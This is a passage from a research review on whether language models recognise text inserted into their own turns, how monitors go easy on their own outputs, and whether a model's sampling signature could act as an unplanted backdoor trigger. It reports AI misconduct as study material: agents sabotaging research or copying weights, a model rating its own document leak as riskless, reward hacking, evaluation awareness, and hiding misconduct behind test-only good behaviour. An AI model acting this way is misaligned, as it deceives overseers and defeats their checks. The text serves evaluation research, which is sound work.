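The other was introduced accidentally by Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing program, which the researchers used. When Inspect reloaded GPT-5.2's saved transcripts, it attached hidden tags with encoded data to the assistant's messages. People viewing the transcripts in Inspect couldn't see these tags, but the tested model could, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as proof that it hadn't written the text. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34% with the tags and 10% without them.

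Misconduct in earlier replies, like failure, may lead a model to deny having written them. In another test, the researchers used 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent does something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying model weights without permission. Opus 4.5 continued each transcript and then answered whether it had written the earlier messages, and in 88% of cases it said it had not.

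The high score may not show strong detection, because the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really done such things to use as controls. A model would also score high if it denied all bad behavior or answered "not me" too readily. Opus 4.6 did the latter in the coding test, where it denied writing nearly every transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

### One replaced turn in a conversation

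These tests used different transcripts for different models, so they can't show which model is best at detection. To compare models fairly, the researchers took 198 conversations from two public collections and replaced one assistant turn in each with text from another source, such as GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 8B. They then gave 14 models the same edited conversations, with the unedited versions as controls.

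The test measures whether a model can tell that one turn doesn't fit the others. It doesn't measure self-recognition, because none of the tested models had taken part in the original conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest AUROC, 0.80, followed by Sonnet 4.5 at 0.76 and Opus 4.5 at 0.75. GPT-5.2 reached 0.66 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.59.

GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini scored between 0.34 and 0.43, so they usually rated the replaced turn as less suspicious than the original. One possible reason is that the original turns were often short and casual, while the replacements were in the polished style of modern assistants. A model that rates assistant-like text as less suspicious would then pick the original turn as the replaced one.

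For any one tested model, the replacement's author made little difference. This suggests the models react to a break in style rather than recognize particular authors. When asked to choose the source of a turn from five options, Opus 4.6 was right 87% of the time, against 20% for random guessing. But replaced turns made up 85% of the items, so a model that always answered "another model" could have scored almost as well.

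The best detectors seemed worst at identifying the foreign sentences. Opus 4.6 had an F1 score of 0.12 and GPT-4o mini 0.55. The researchers infer that finding the foreign sentences is a separate skill from detection. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it counted every sentence of a replaced turn as foreign. A model that correctly names only the most telling sentence out of 13 gets an F1 of 0.14, while one that lists most of the sentences scores much higher, even if it has noticed nothing.

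When the models only had to continue these conversations, fewer than 1% of any model's 2,772 replies mentioned tampering. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, a turn had been replaced with an apology for not knowing a piece of software. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it carried on as if the turn weren't there.

Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever brought up, without being asked, the possibility that someone else had written their earlier replies. In one case, an earlier turn had the assistant boasting of identity theft and phone cloning. Opus 4.5 replied that these were "not things I would actually say" and refused to help.

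### More cautious findings

In March 2026, three months before the paper, four of its six authors published a more guarded summary in a forum post, *Prefill awareness* (Africa, Souly and colleagues). The post described the ability as inconsistent across models and datasets, shallow and rarely spontaneous, whereas the paper calls it "substantial". The paper's word is fair for Claude models when they are asked directly about tampering, but the post's description better fits the other models and the agent transcripts.

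In 2025, Cywiński, Bussmann and colleagues concluded in *Current LLMs seem to rarely detect CoT tampering* that models seldom notice changes to their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. The later results don't overturn this for most models. Half of the models in the preference test hardly ever flagged inserted reasoning, and Claude's high rates came from asking it directly and from putting the reasoning in an unusual place.

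Results are somewhat better for edited stories. In *Detecting Foreign Content in Self-Generated Text*, Zhu, Bassman and colleagues had one model write a story, then had the same model or another one change part of it. The first model then had to find the change. Across six models and 36,000 stories, accuracy was consistently above chance but varied widely between pairs of models. Model A could be good at finding model B's edits without B being good at finding A's.

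The task was easier in one respect, because the model only had to say where the change was, not whether there was one. Accuracy fell as the stories got longer, and changes near the beginning or end were the hardest to find. The effect of length is consistent with the theory that longer texts carry more evidence, because the evidence here lies in and around one edited passage, and a longer story only adds places to search. Each doubling of the number of candidate passages halves the prior odds on the right one, so the model needs another ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of evidence to be equally sure.

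All of these studies predate the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Newer models are far better at identifying the source of a text in general, so their detection rates could well be higher. Outsiders may find this hard to check, because only 23 of the 75 combinations of model and provider that the researchers tried reliably continued an inserted text, and Anthropic has since restricted prefills further.

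### What evaluators can do

Safety researchers insert text to put a model in situations that would rarely arise on their own. For example, the test with 500 transcripts of misconduct measures whether a model will continue something harmful that it seems to have started. GPT-5.2 declined to continue in about 94% of cases, and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in about 58%.

The newer model may be better behaved, or better at recognizing that the earlier actions were wrong. It may also have recognized that someone else wrote them, or that it was being tested. In the last two cases, its score is weaker evidence of what it would do after taking such actions itself. A model could hide misconduct by behaving well after inserted text and continuing the misconduct after its own. To do so consistently, it would have to recognize inserted histories reliably and never mistake its own for one. The tested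 models were far from that reliable, but the results can mislead even without deception if a model returns to its usual behavior more readily after text unlike its own.

Evaluators can make inserted text harder to detect by basing it on the model's own writing. When the researchers had the tested model write the insertions in imitation of five of its own unedited replies, Opus 4.5's detection rates fell from 34% to 6%, from 35% to 0%, and from 9% to 0%. Sonnet 4.5's rate for inserted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance fell by less, so text that a model doesn't flag may still affect it differently from text it produced normally.

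A stricter method is to sample many replies to the real prompt and keep those that show the behavior in question. The model has then sampled every token in context, so the text is entirely on-policy. This works only if the behavior isn't too rare. If it appears in one reply in 10,000, finding each example takes about 10,000 samples.

The results are also a reason to report detection and resistance separately. Opus 4.5 often flagged an inserted opening and then followed it, but it seldom flagged an inserted earlier reply, even though it often abandoned it. A single "awareness" score would hide this difference. Asking about authorship in several wordings, after the model has answered, helps show how much the question itself contributes to the result. A warning beforehand changes the behavior the test is meant to measure.

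Evaluators need untouched controls to interpret any detection rate. A model that flagged 88% of inserted transcripts as someone else's, but also 80% of its own, would have a balanced accuracy of only 54%. If a model has produced no examples of serious misconduct, evaluators can at least use its harmless transcripts from similar tasks as controls, matched for length and task success. Inserted and control transcripts should pass through the same software, and someone should read the raw requests that reach the model, because the ordinary transcript viewer didn't show the tags that gave away GPT-5.2's messages.

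## How does a model behave differently on its own text?

Researchers have measured several differences between how models behave after their own text and after other text, but most experiments vary more than one thing at once. The cause could be the text's statistics, such as how well the model predicted each word, its content, such as a mistake that would mislead any reader, or the label that marks it as the assistant's. If human text with the same content and label had the same effect, the model would not be responding to a signature of its own sampling.

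### Exposure bias

Early language models were often recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update an internal state at each step. They were trained to predict each word of a human text from the human words before it, a method called teacher forcing, but in use they had to continue from their own words. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) warned in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* that this mismatch could make errors accumulate quickly. One odd word creates an unfamiliar context, which makes another odd word more likely. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) calls the problem exposure bias, since training exposes the model only to human text.

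Scheduled sampling, the remedy that Bengio and colleagues proposed, replaces some of the human words in the training input with the network's own predictions, and replaces more of them as training goes on. But the network still has to predict the original next word, which may no longer fit. If the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the network has so far produced "I took a walk", training teaches it to add "walk" a second time.

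Lamb, Goyal and colleagues (2016), in *Professor Forcing*, tried instead to make the network's internal activity the same in both modes. They trained a second network, the discriminator, to tell from the first network's internal states and predictions whether it was reading human text or its own samples. If D is the probability that the discriminator gives to "human text", the first network's training minimized

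−ln P(human text) − ln D(activity on its own samples)

The first term rewards good predictions of human text. The second penalizes activity that lets the discriminator identify the network's own samples. This second term is 4.6 when the discriminator gives a probability of 0.01 to "human text", and 0.69 when it gives 0.5, which is no better than chance. To keep the two networks in balance, the researchers stopped training the discriminator when its accuracy rose above 99%, and used its signal only when its accuracy was above 75%.

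After ordinary training, a voice-synthesis network had clearly different internal states 500 steps into a sequence, depending on whether it was reading real data or its own output. With Professor Forcing, the two sets of states largely overlapped, and the average distance between them fell from 22.8 to 16.4. The gains on text were small. A character-level network for English improved from 1.50 to 1.48 bits per character, and a word-level network didn't improve.

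Professor Forcing showed early on that a network's activity can reveal whether it is reading its own output. Like the later probes on chat models, it didn't show that the network itself used the difference in activity. After 500 steps, the network's samples may also have drifted so far from real speech that any network would have processed them differently.

### Do errors really accumulate?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the most direct comparison in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a transformer trained on Wikipedia articles a passage of 20 to 60 tokens, written either by a human or by the model itself, and had it continue the passage. If exposure bias were serious, the human passages should have led to much better continuations.

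People rated the continuations from 0 to 5. After 60 tokens, the average quality rating was 3.61 for continuations of human passages and 3.59 for continuations of the model's own. Ratings of how well the continuation fit the passage were 3.93 and 3.80. Neither gap clearly grew with length. Human passages with their words in random order hurt the model's writing much more than its own passages did, but the damage faded as it wrote more.

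One comparison model, ScratchGAN, was trained without teacher forcing, and in most measurements it predicted slightly better after its own passages than after human ones. Whether a model handles its own text better or worse than human text may therefore depend on which it was trained on. Assistants trained with reinforcement learning also learn from their own samples, so the original worry may apply less to them.

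Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion with the smallest GPT-2. They measured the model's error at each token as the divergence between its predictions and those of a reference model, or oracle. If ε is the average error per token on human text and R is the total error over l tokens of the model's own text, the excess error is

(R − lε) / (lε)

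Arora and colleagues found that a model's error per token was 39% higher on its own text than on human text with plain sampling, and 61% higher with greedy decoding. With plain sampling, for example, an error of 0.10 nats per token on human text would become 0.139 on the model's own. The total error grew nearly as the square of the text's length, whereas a constant error per token would make it grow in proportion to the length.

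Length may explain part of the disagreement, since Arora and colleagues followed texts for up to 512 tokens and He and colleagues mostly stopped at 60. The oracle may also have contributed. It was another GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, so its predictions may have been unreliable in machine-written contexts. He and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by using a large model's text in place of human text, so they could compute the correct probabilities for any passage. They trained a smaller model on that text, and its errors were at most 3% larger after its own passages than after the large model's.

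The question is still open. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites research linking exposure bias to invented content in machine translation, but also cites doubts about how large the bias is in open-ended writing. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of Arora and colleagues' measure to check small models trained to imitate larger ones.

These models had no user or assistant turns, so the speaker label can't be the cause. But the effect doesn't require the model to have written the text, since any text with enough errors can mislead a model, as the shuffled human passages did.

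### Repeating earlier mistakes

A similar problem appears in chat models over many turns. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect in the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of seven models, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its attempts.

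Some decline is inevitable, because a model that gets each turn right 99% of the time has an even chance of a mistake within 69 turns (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69). But accuracy in individual turns also fell as the task went on. Wrong totals carried over from earlier turns don't explain this, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

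To find the reason, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and chose how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. Accuracy at that turn fell steadily as the history contained more errors, even in larger models.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns helped a model that didn't reason, which is further evidence that the errors in the context lowered accuracy.

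Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning, but the models hadn't made these errors themselves. A history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total a likely continuation, just as examples in a prompt show a model what kind of answer to give, so the content is enough to cause the effect. The researchers didn't test the same wrong totals in the user's messages, so the assistant label may add to it.

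They also read records of failed runs on three benchmarks for AI agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, people can often disagree about whether a step in such a task was a mistake.

### Overlooking errors in the assistant's turn

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did vary the label. The same error, such as "1 + 1 = 3", appeared either in the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply, and the model continued from there. Some of the errors were trivial wrong answers, some were mistakes that GPT-4.1 had added to solutions of math problems, and some were real mistakes by other language models. Tsui measured the "blind spot" as

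1 − (accuracy with the error in the assistant's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, and 20% of the time when it is in the model's own turn, has a blind spot of 75%, which is the relative drop in accuracy. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that didn't reason before answering, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models could recognize many of the errors, since they corrected them in the user's turn.

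The errors came from the same source in both conditions, so the text's statistics can't explain the gap. But the conditions differed in position as well as label. The model was in the middle of a reply when the error was in the assistant's turn, and starting a new one when it was in the user's turn. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate a speaker's role from position in the conversation.

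Experiments on the activations of two small models support role or position as the cause. Tsui averaged the difference in activations between the two conditions at the last token of the error. Subtracting this average while the model processed an error in its own turn made it correct more errors. A random change of the same size generally had little effect.

Training data seems to be one reason for the blind spot. Words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", are almost absent from ordinary collections of example replies but common in examples of reasoning. After Tsui fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3% with no training. This addition raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 12% to 87% with reasoning turned off. Models trained to reason had little or no blind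 spot, so the effect is probably small in most of the strongest models of late 2026.

The blind spot is also a poor measure of how often models overlook errors they could have corrected. Tsui collected errors that models had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. They may be unable to recognize the rest, whoever they are attributed to.

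### Monitors that go easy on themselves

Developers sometimes have a model check its own work, for example by asking a coding assistant whether its change is safe to adopt. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this role. The models rated code changes (patches) and other actions from 0 to 10. Each patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, in an earlier assistant turn, or in the same turn as the rating.

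GPT-5 rated its own patches for real software bugs, and the software's tests showed which patches worked. When the patches were in a user's message, its ratings separated working patches from faulty ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier assistant turn and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated it in the same turn, mainly because GPT-5 rated its faulty patches higher in these two settings.

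The effect was sometimes much larger. In one setting, hidden instructions in the code had led models to write insecure patches, and a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the monitor's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself. Shifts this large in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Unlike the blind spot and self-conditioning, this bias didn't disappear when models reasoned first.

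The bias was strong only when the monitor had written the text itself and the text appeared in the assistant's turn. Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect. Average ratings stayed within about half a point of those for patches attributed to another model or to nobody. Putting another model's text in the assistant's turn wasn't enough either. Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches stayed at 0.99 even when they were in an assistant turn. Across pairs of models, the bias was strongest when monitors rated their own text, but in a user's message they were hardly more lenient towards their own outputs than towards other models'.

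Khullar and colleagues conclude that models recognize their own answers in some way. Their result is the best behavioral evidence so far that authorship matters, but it could also arise without recognition if a model is less critical of any text in the assistant's turn. This would matter most for mistakes that the model finds plausible, as its own usually are. Another model's mistake may look so obvious that it gets a low rating in both the user's and the assistant's turn. To check this, researchers could choose patches by other authors that the monitor rates as highly as its own faulty ones in a user's message, then move both to the assistant's turn. If the ratings rose equally, authorship wouldn't be needed to explain the effect.

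The text before the rating may also matter. A commenter on the forum post *Self-Attribution Bias* asked how much of the effect comes from having the content in the context twice, and how much comes from the steps that led to that content.

The bias also appeared in other settings without the model's own text. In *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, models that researchers had forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation. But when ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, framing the essays as their own made three models more lenient and seven harsher. The average change ranged from 0.74 points more lenient for Claude 3.5 Haiku to 2.42 points harsher for Gemma 3 27B.

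### Do judges simply prefer predictable text?

In most tests of self-preference, the judge isn't told who wrote the text, so any bias must come from the text itself. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared the judgments of eight models with people's votes on pairs of chatbot replies. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own reply, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. Wataoka and colleagues measure GPT-4's bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52. In one case, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 went straight to the list. People preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own.

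Wataoka and colleagues suggest that judges favor text with low perplexity, and that their own text usually has low perplexity. They tested this on six open models by sorting pairs of replies by their difference in perplexity. Four of the six favored the lower-perplexity reply more strongly than people did. For most models, the pattern was about the same whether or not one of the replies was the judge's own.

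On this account, a judge can favor its own text without seeing a label or recognizing the text as its own, and it should favor equally predictable human text just as much. The evidence is incomplete, because the researchers couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the model with the strongest bias. Predictability also can't be the only influence on how a judge rates its own text, since oasst-pythia-12b, one of the four models that clearly favored predictable text, rated its own replies lower than people did.

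Part of the apparent bias also comes from ordinary mistakes. A judge that got a question wrong may well vote for a wrong answer no matter which model wrote it. Researchers corrected for this by comparing votes for the judge's own wrong answers with votes for other models' wrong answers. After the correction, only 51% of the initial findings on 37,448 queries remained statistically significant.

### Small changes of wording

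If judges favor their own responses because the wording is familiar, changing a few words should weaken the bias. Researchers tested this with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model answered and explained its choice, then judged its own response against another model's in cases where only one of the two was right. Replacing two words in the judge's response with synonyms made judges less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Overall accuracy rose for six of nine judges. Synonyms can make a response slightly worse, but the same changes had less effect on judges that hadn't written either response.

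The researchers take this as evidence that the changes disrupt self-recognition. The predictability account implies the same result. Suppose a synonym has a surprisal of 6 nats for every judge, while the original word had a surprisal of 1 nat for the model that wrote it and 3 nats for another model. In a 50-token response, two such replacements raise the average surprisal by 2 × 5/50 = 0.20 nats for the model that wrote it and by 2 × 3/50 = 0.12 nats for the other model. The model that wrote the response would therefore react more strongly even if it could not recognize its own text.

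In a second test, each judge first rewrote the other model's response in its own words, so that both responses had a similar style. The researchers expected this to remove the bias, but the judges preferred their own wrong answers more often than before. Once the styles were similar, they apparently chose the answer they agreed with. Rewording can't remove this part of the bias because it depends on content.

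The researchers then tested the effect of style separately from content by combining the other model's correct answer with reasons the judge had written. The three strongest judges became more willing to choose that answer, though this may be partly because stronger models tend to write better reasons. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes an initial attempt to reduce self-preference by changing the style of replies and the data used in post-training. Recognition may still contribute to self-preference, since Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored its own summaries more after it was trained to recognize them.

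### The effects by cause

The last column of the table gives the result to expect if a human had written the text in the same place.

| Effect | Text in the experiments | Likely cause | With human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accumulate in long texts | The model's own samples | Content and statistics | Similar, if equally faulty |
| Earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes | Invented answers | Content | Similar |
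| Errors in the assistant's turn go uncorrected | Inserted errors | Label or position | Similar |
| Monitors are lenient towards their own patches | The monitor's own patches and other models' | Label together with some feature of the monitor's own text | Probably weaker |
| Judges favor predictable replies | Replies by many models | Statistics | Similar, if equally predictable |
| Judges favor answers they agree with | The judge's own answers and other models' | Content | Similar |

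Most of these effects don't require the model to have sampled the text, so they aren't evidence that it reacts to a signature. The preference for predictable replies is a reaction to statistics that are common in sampled text but can also occur in other text. The lower entropy of chat models on their own replies may be a similar reaction. Only Khullar and colleagues varied both the author and the speaker label, and they found that the combination mattered. They compared patches by different models, so testing how monitors treat human text would require putting human patches of similar quality in the assistant's turn.

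## Could the signature of sampled text act as a hidden trigger?

A language model might behave differently when it continues text it sampled itself than when it continues human text, because it responds to the signature of its own sampling. Researchers call this kind of change in behavior a backdoor, and the input feature that causes it a trigger. Attackers or researchers planted most known backdoors, but this one would arise by accident.

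To isolate the effect of authorship, we hold the request, the speaker labels and the content of the history fixed. The model does something harmful at rate r_own when it sampled the history itself, and at rate r_human when a person wrote the history. The conjecture is that these rates differ because of the signature.

### Four conditions

| Condition | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Sampled text carries a signature | Strong, especially for assistants |
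| The model computes it while reading | Good for large post-trained models, though mostly from comparisons with other models' text |
| Some behavior depends on it | Mild effects, such as greater certainty about the next word; nothing on refusals or harmful acts |
| Training created this dependence or failed to remove it | Possible in principle, but no known case |

Even base models meet the first condition. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), a trained detector was 97.3% accurate on text from a base model. It made no mistakes on text from versions of the model that had preference or reasoning training, although the test sets were small.

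The second condition is hard to judge from models' answers. In a pilot study by Laubrock, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote German group-chat messages in the style of students, then judged whether a human or an AI had written each message. GPT-5.4 labeled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Opus 4.6 at most 14%. Yet Opus 4.6's confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones 69% to 90% of the time, depending on the prompt. A trigger could rely on such information even if the model's answers don't reveal it.

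An unreliable trigger would be hard to hide. Suppose the model has an internal detector for its own text, and it acts harmfully in 5% of cases when the detector fires and never otherwise. If the detector fires on 80% of the model's own histories and 20% of human ones, r_own is 4% and r_human is 1%. A test with 1,000 human histories would produce about ten harmful acts. To keep the expected number below one, the detector would have to fire on fewer than 2% of human histories. This limit would be easier to meet with long histories, because each token adds evidence of authorship.

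### Continuing as an AI would

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes how authorship could matter to a model that only predicts text. It treats such a model as inferring what situation could have produced the text so far, then predicting what would come next in that situation. If an AI seems to have written the text, the best prediction is what an AI would write next.

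For example, they had a GPT-3.5 model write a bland article about the future of AI. The model listed the author as "an AI writer" when they asked for one at the end of the article, and as "Sophia" when they asked at the beginning. They caution that post-training may have made this model more likely to call itself an AI, and that a line about the author may be more common at the end of AI-written articles.

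Hubinger and colleagues expect models to infer that an AI wrote a text more often as AI text fills the internet and AI systems improve. Similarly, an exceptionally strong chess game was probably played by a human grandmaster in 1990, but by a computer in 2022. The danger is that a model might expect the AI author to be hostile and imitate it. Even a rough imitation could do harm, so the model wouldn't need to be very capable.

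They also discuss a model that concludes it is predicting its own output. Any continuation it produces is then a correct prediction, so it's hard to guarantee anything about what the model will do. They expect developers to fix this anyway, because such a model would be useless, but they see less commercial pressure to stop models from imitating other AIs.

Sampling alone doesn't make a perfectly calibrated predictor more suspicious. Let w be the probability it gives to an AI author. Its next-token prediction mixes what it expects from each kind of author:

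q(x) = w × q_AI(x) + (1 − w) × q_human(x)

After token x, Bayes' theorem changes w to w × q_AI(x) / q(x). If the model draws x from q, the average of the new value is

Σ q(x) × w × q_AI(x) / q(x) = w

Suppose the model gives a probability w of 10% that the author is an AI, and that an AI would choose the likelier of two words 90% of the time and a human 70%. The model then samples the likelier word 72% of the time. Sampling it raises w to 12.5%, and sampling the other word lowers w to 3.6%. Weighted by how often each word is sampled, the average w is still 10%. Over a long text, w may move close to 0% or 100%, but it ends up near 100% only about one time in ten.

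Lowering the temperature upsets this balance. At 0.5, the model chooses the likelier word 87% of the time, and w averages 11.3% after one word. A few dozen such choices would typically push w past 50%. Post-training can also upset the balance, and so can a model being better at judging finished text than at writing it. Hubinger and colleagues expect models to be better at judging, because some things are easier to check than to produce. For example, a model might notice that the factors it invented for a huge number don't multiply to that number.

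It's unclear whether post-trained models still work this way, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) leaves the question open. Post-training may leave the model a predictor and only fix which character it continues. The AI author it predicts would then be the helpful assistant from its training, and recognizing its own text could make it behave better. Or post-training may turn the model into an agent with its own aims. The prediction route therefore doesn't establish whether behavior would improve or worsen.

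Hubinger and colleagues also left open how well models can tell AI text from human text, and whether they do better or worse when the AI text is their own. The newest models are very good at telling AI text from human text, but results on their own text are mixed. These results don't show whether a model that infers an AI author then writes what it thinks an AI would write.

### Authorship as a sign of deployment

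A model could also use authorship to tell whether it is in training or in use. If it continued only human text in training and only its own text in use, the presence of its signature would perfectly distinguish use from training. Training would then never have corrected anything the model did when continuing its own text.

But training can't teach a model to treat two kinds of context differently if it only ever contains one. Let Y be the output that training rewards, A the author of the context, and C the rest of the context, such as its content and labels. Training rewards the use of authorship only if A helps to predict Y once C is known:

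I(Y; A | C) > 0

Here I is the conditional mutual information, the average number of nats that A adds. If someone else wrote every training context, A never varies and I is zero. The model could still behave badly after its own text because its training generalizes poorly, much as in exposure bias. A systematic switch to harmful behavior would require something more, such as a model that already has a harmful aim and infers from its own text that training is over. In the online edition, evhub and colleagues think such deception is less likely in models trained purely to predict, because prediction is a simple goal to learn.

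The stage at which training stops makes a large difference:

| Latest stage | Who wrote the text the model continues | What the model's own signature could indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, plus some earlier models | That the model is in use |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually people or other models | That the model is in use |
| Preference training | Other models, or the model itself | That the model is in use, if its own samples were left out |
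| Reinforcement learning | The model itself, after a user's request | Little about whether the model is in use |

The risk is greatest for a model that developers release after supervised fine-tuning on text written by others. G. and Lindsey found that Olmo 3 already had lower entropy on its own text at that stage, before it had trained on any of that text. Such a model could therefore detect its own text without ever having received feedback on how it behaves after doing so.

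Reinforcement learning weakens the link between the model's own text and deployment. The beginning of each sampled answer is the context for the rest, so the model gets feedback on what it does after its own text. Suppose the model's own text makes up a share s of the contexts in training and nearly all contexts in deployment. The presence of its own text in the context then raises the odds that the model is deployed rather than in training by a factor of about 1/s, which is 100 if s is 1% and 2 if s is 50%.

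This doesn't guarantee that behavior carries over to every situation. Reinforcement learning may cover mathematics and code but few long conversations, and developers may change the sampling settings after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks. Safety training with human feedback removed the resulting misbehavior from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests with agent tasks. The models wrote their own replies in both kinds of test, so the difference probably came from the type of task, not from who wrote the text.

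### Tests with borrowed text

After reinforcement learning, text in the assistant's turn that the model didn't write could become the more useful clue. If such text appeared in 1% of ordinary conversations and 50% of safety tests, seeing it would raise the odds that a conversation is a test by a factor of 50.

OpenAI has nearly tested whether such text changes behavior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real conversations up to a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They measured the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's replies, both in conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment and in conversations from its own. The rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5, so GPT-5.2's text evidently didn't come close to eliminating any of these behaviors.

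The comparison can't isolate the effect of authorship, because users may also have asked about different things. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, so their texts may be too similar to reveal an effect. The comparison also provides little evidence about human text in the assistant's turn.

Differences between test and deployment environments could change a model's behavior in a way that looks like a hidden trigger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking", a way of gaming its training rewards, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the rate in deployment was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools worked.

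OpenAI forecast misbehavior rates from WildChat, a public collection of much older conversations with earlier models, and the forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with rates in current use. This would be surprising if text by other models greatly changed how current models behave, although a correlation across categories could miss a change in just one of them.

A model can also use easier clues than authorship to detect a test. Anthropic notes that the instructions, tools and code invented by automated auditors often reveal the test. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang et al., 2025) trained a probe on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to separate tests from real use. The probe classified every prompt in one deception test and 94% of those in another as test-like. Some prompts contained dialogues scripted by another model, and the probe tended to score the deceptive scripts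 as more test-like than the honest ones. Llama had written neither kind, so authorship can't explain that difference.

A model's behavior may also depend on whether it believes anyone is checking. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning focused on capabilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3, a reasoning model, wrote that it was undergoing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. If such a model behaved well only when it expected oversight, testers could see good behavior after inserted text and worse behavior in use, the same pattern an authorship trigger would produce.

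### What planted triggers show

In the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a chosen trigger was present. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to expose it.

That result doesn't carry over directly to a model's own signature. A rare trigger can be absent from later training, so the bad behavior never appears and never receives a low score. But the model's own signature is in every answer it samples during reinforcement learning, so harmful behavior triggered by it would keep appearing, and training would discourage that behavior whenever the harm lowered the score. A closer parallel to *Sleeper Agents* is a trigger found in text the model didn't write, or in a kind of its own text that training doesn't cover.

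A trigger can be more abstract than a fixed phrase. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, also from 2024, researchers trained models to misbehave when shown news from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, harmless and honest replies removed these backdoors more easily than ones with simpler triggers, but the difference was smaller in the larger model they tested.

The style of machine text can be a trigger too. In *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) planted backdoors in programs that classify news and reviews. The backdoor was meant to make the classifier assign a label of the attacker's choice to any text that a language model had rewritten. It did so 97.35% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by only 1.81 percentage points.

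Longer texts made the trigger more reliable. When ChatGPT rewrote the text, the attack on one classifier worked on 90% of single sentences from film reviews and 99% of much longer Yelp reviews. After further training on clean data, the rates fell to 56% and 97%. The classifiers learned to act on a signature without an obvious keyword. However, they chose among a few labels instead of writing text, and the signature came from another model.

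Auditors can come close to a trigger and still not find it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a reconstruction of the *Sleeper Agents* setup in which the trigger was a marker containing the word "deployment". The method listed similar phrases about deployment first, but none set off the behavior. Likewise, asking a model about authorship might not set off a behavior triggered by the statistics of thousands of its own tokens.

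All these experiments show what a model can learn when someone repeatedly pairs a trigger with a behavior in the training data and makes sure no simpler cue predicts that behavior. Ordinary training may contain no such pairing, or the model may learn a more obvious cue, such as the topic. The success of planted triggers is therefore weak evidence of how likely an authorship trigger is to arise without being planted.

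### Triggers that nobody planted

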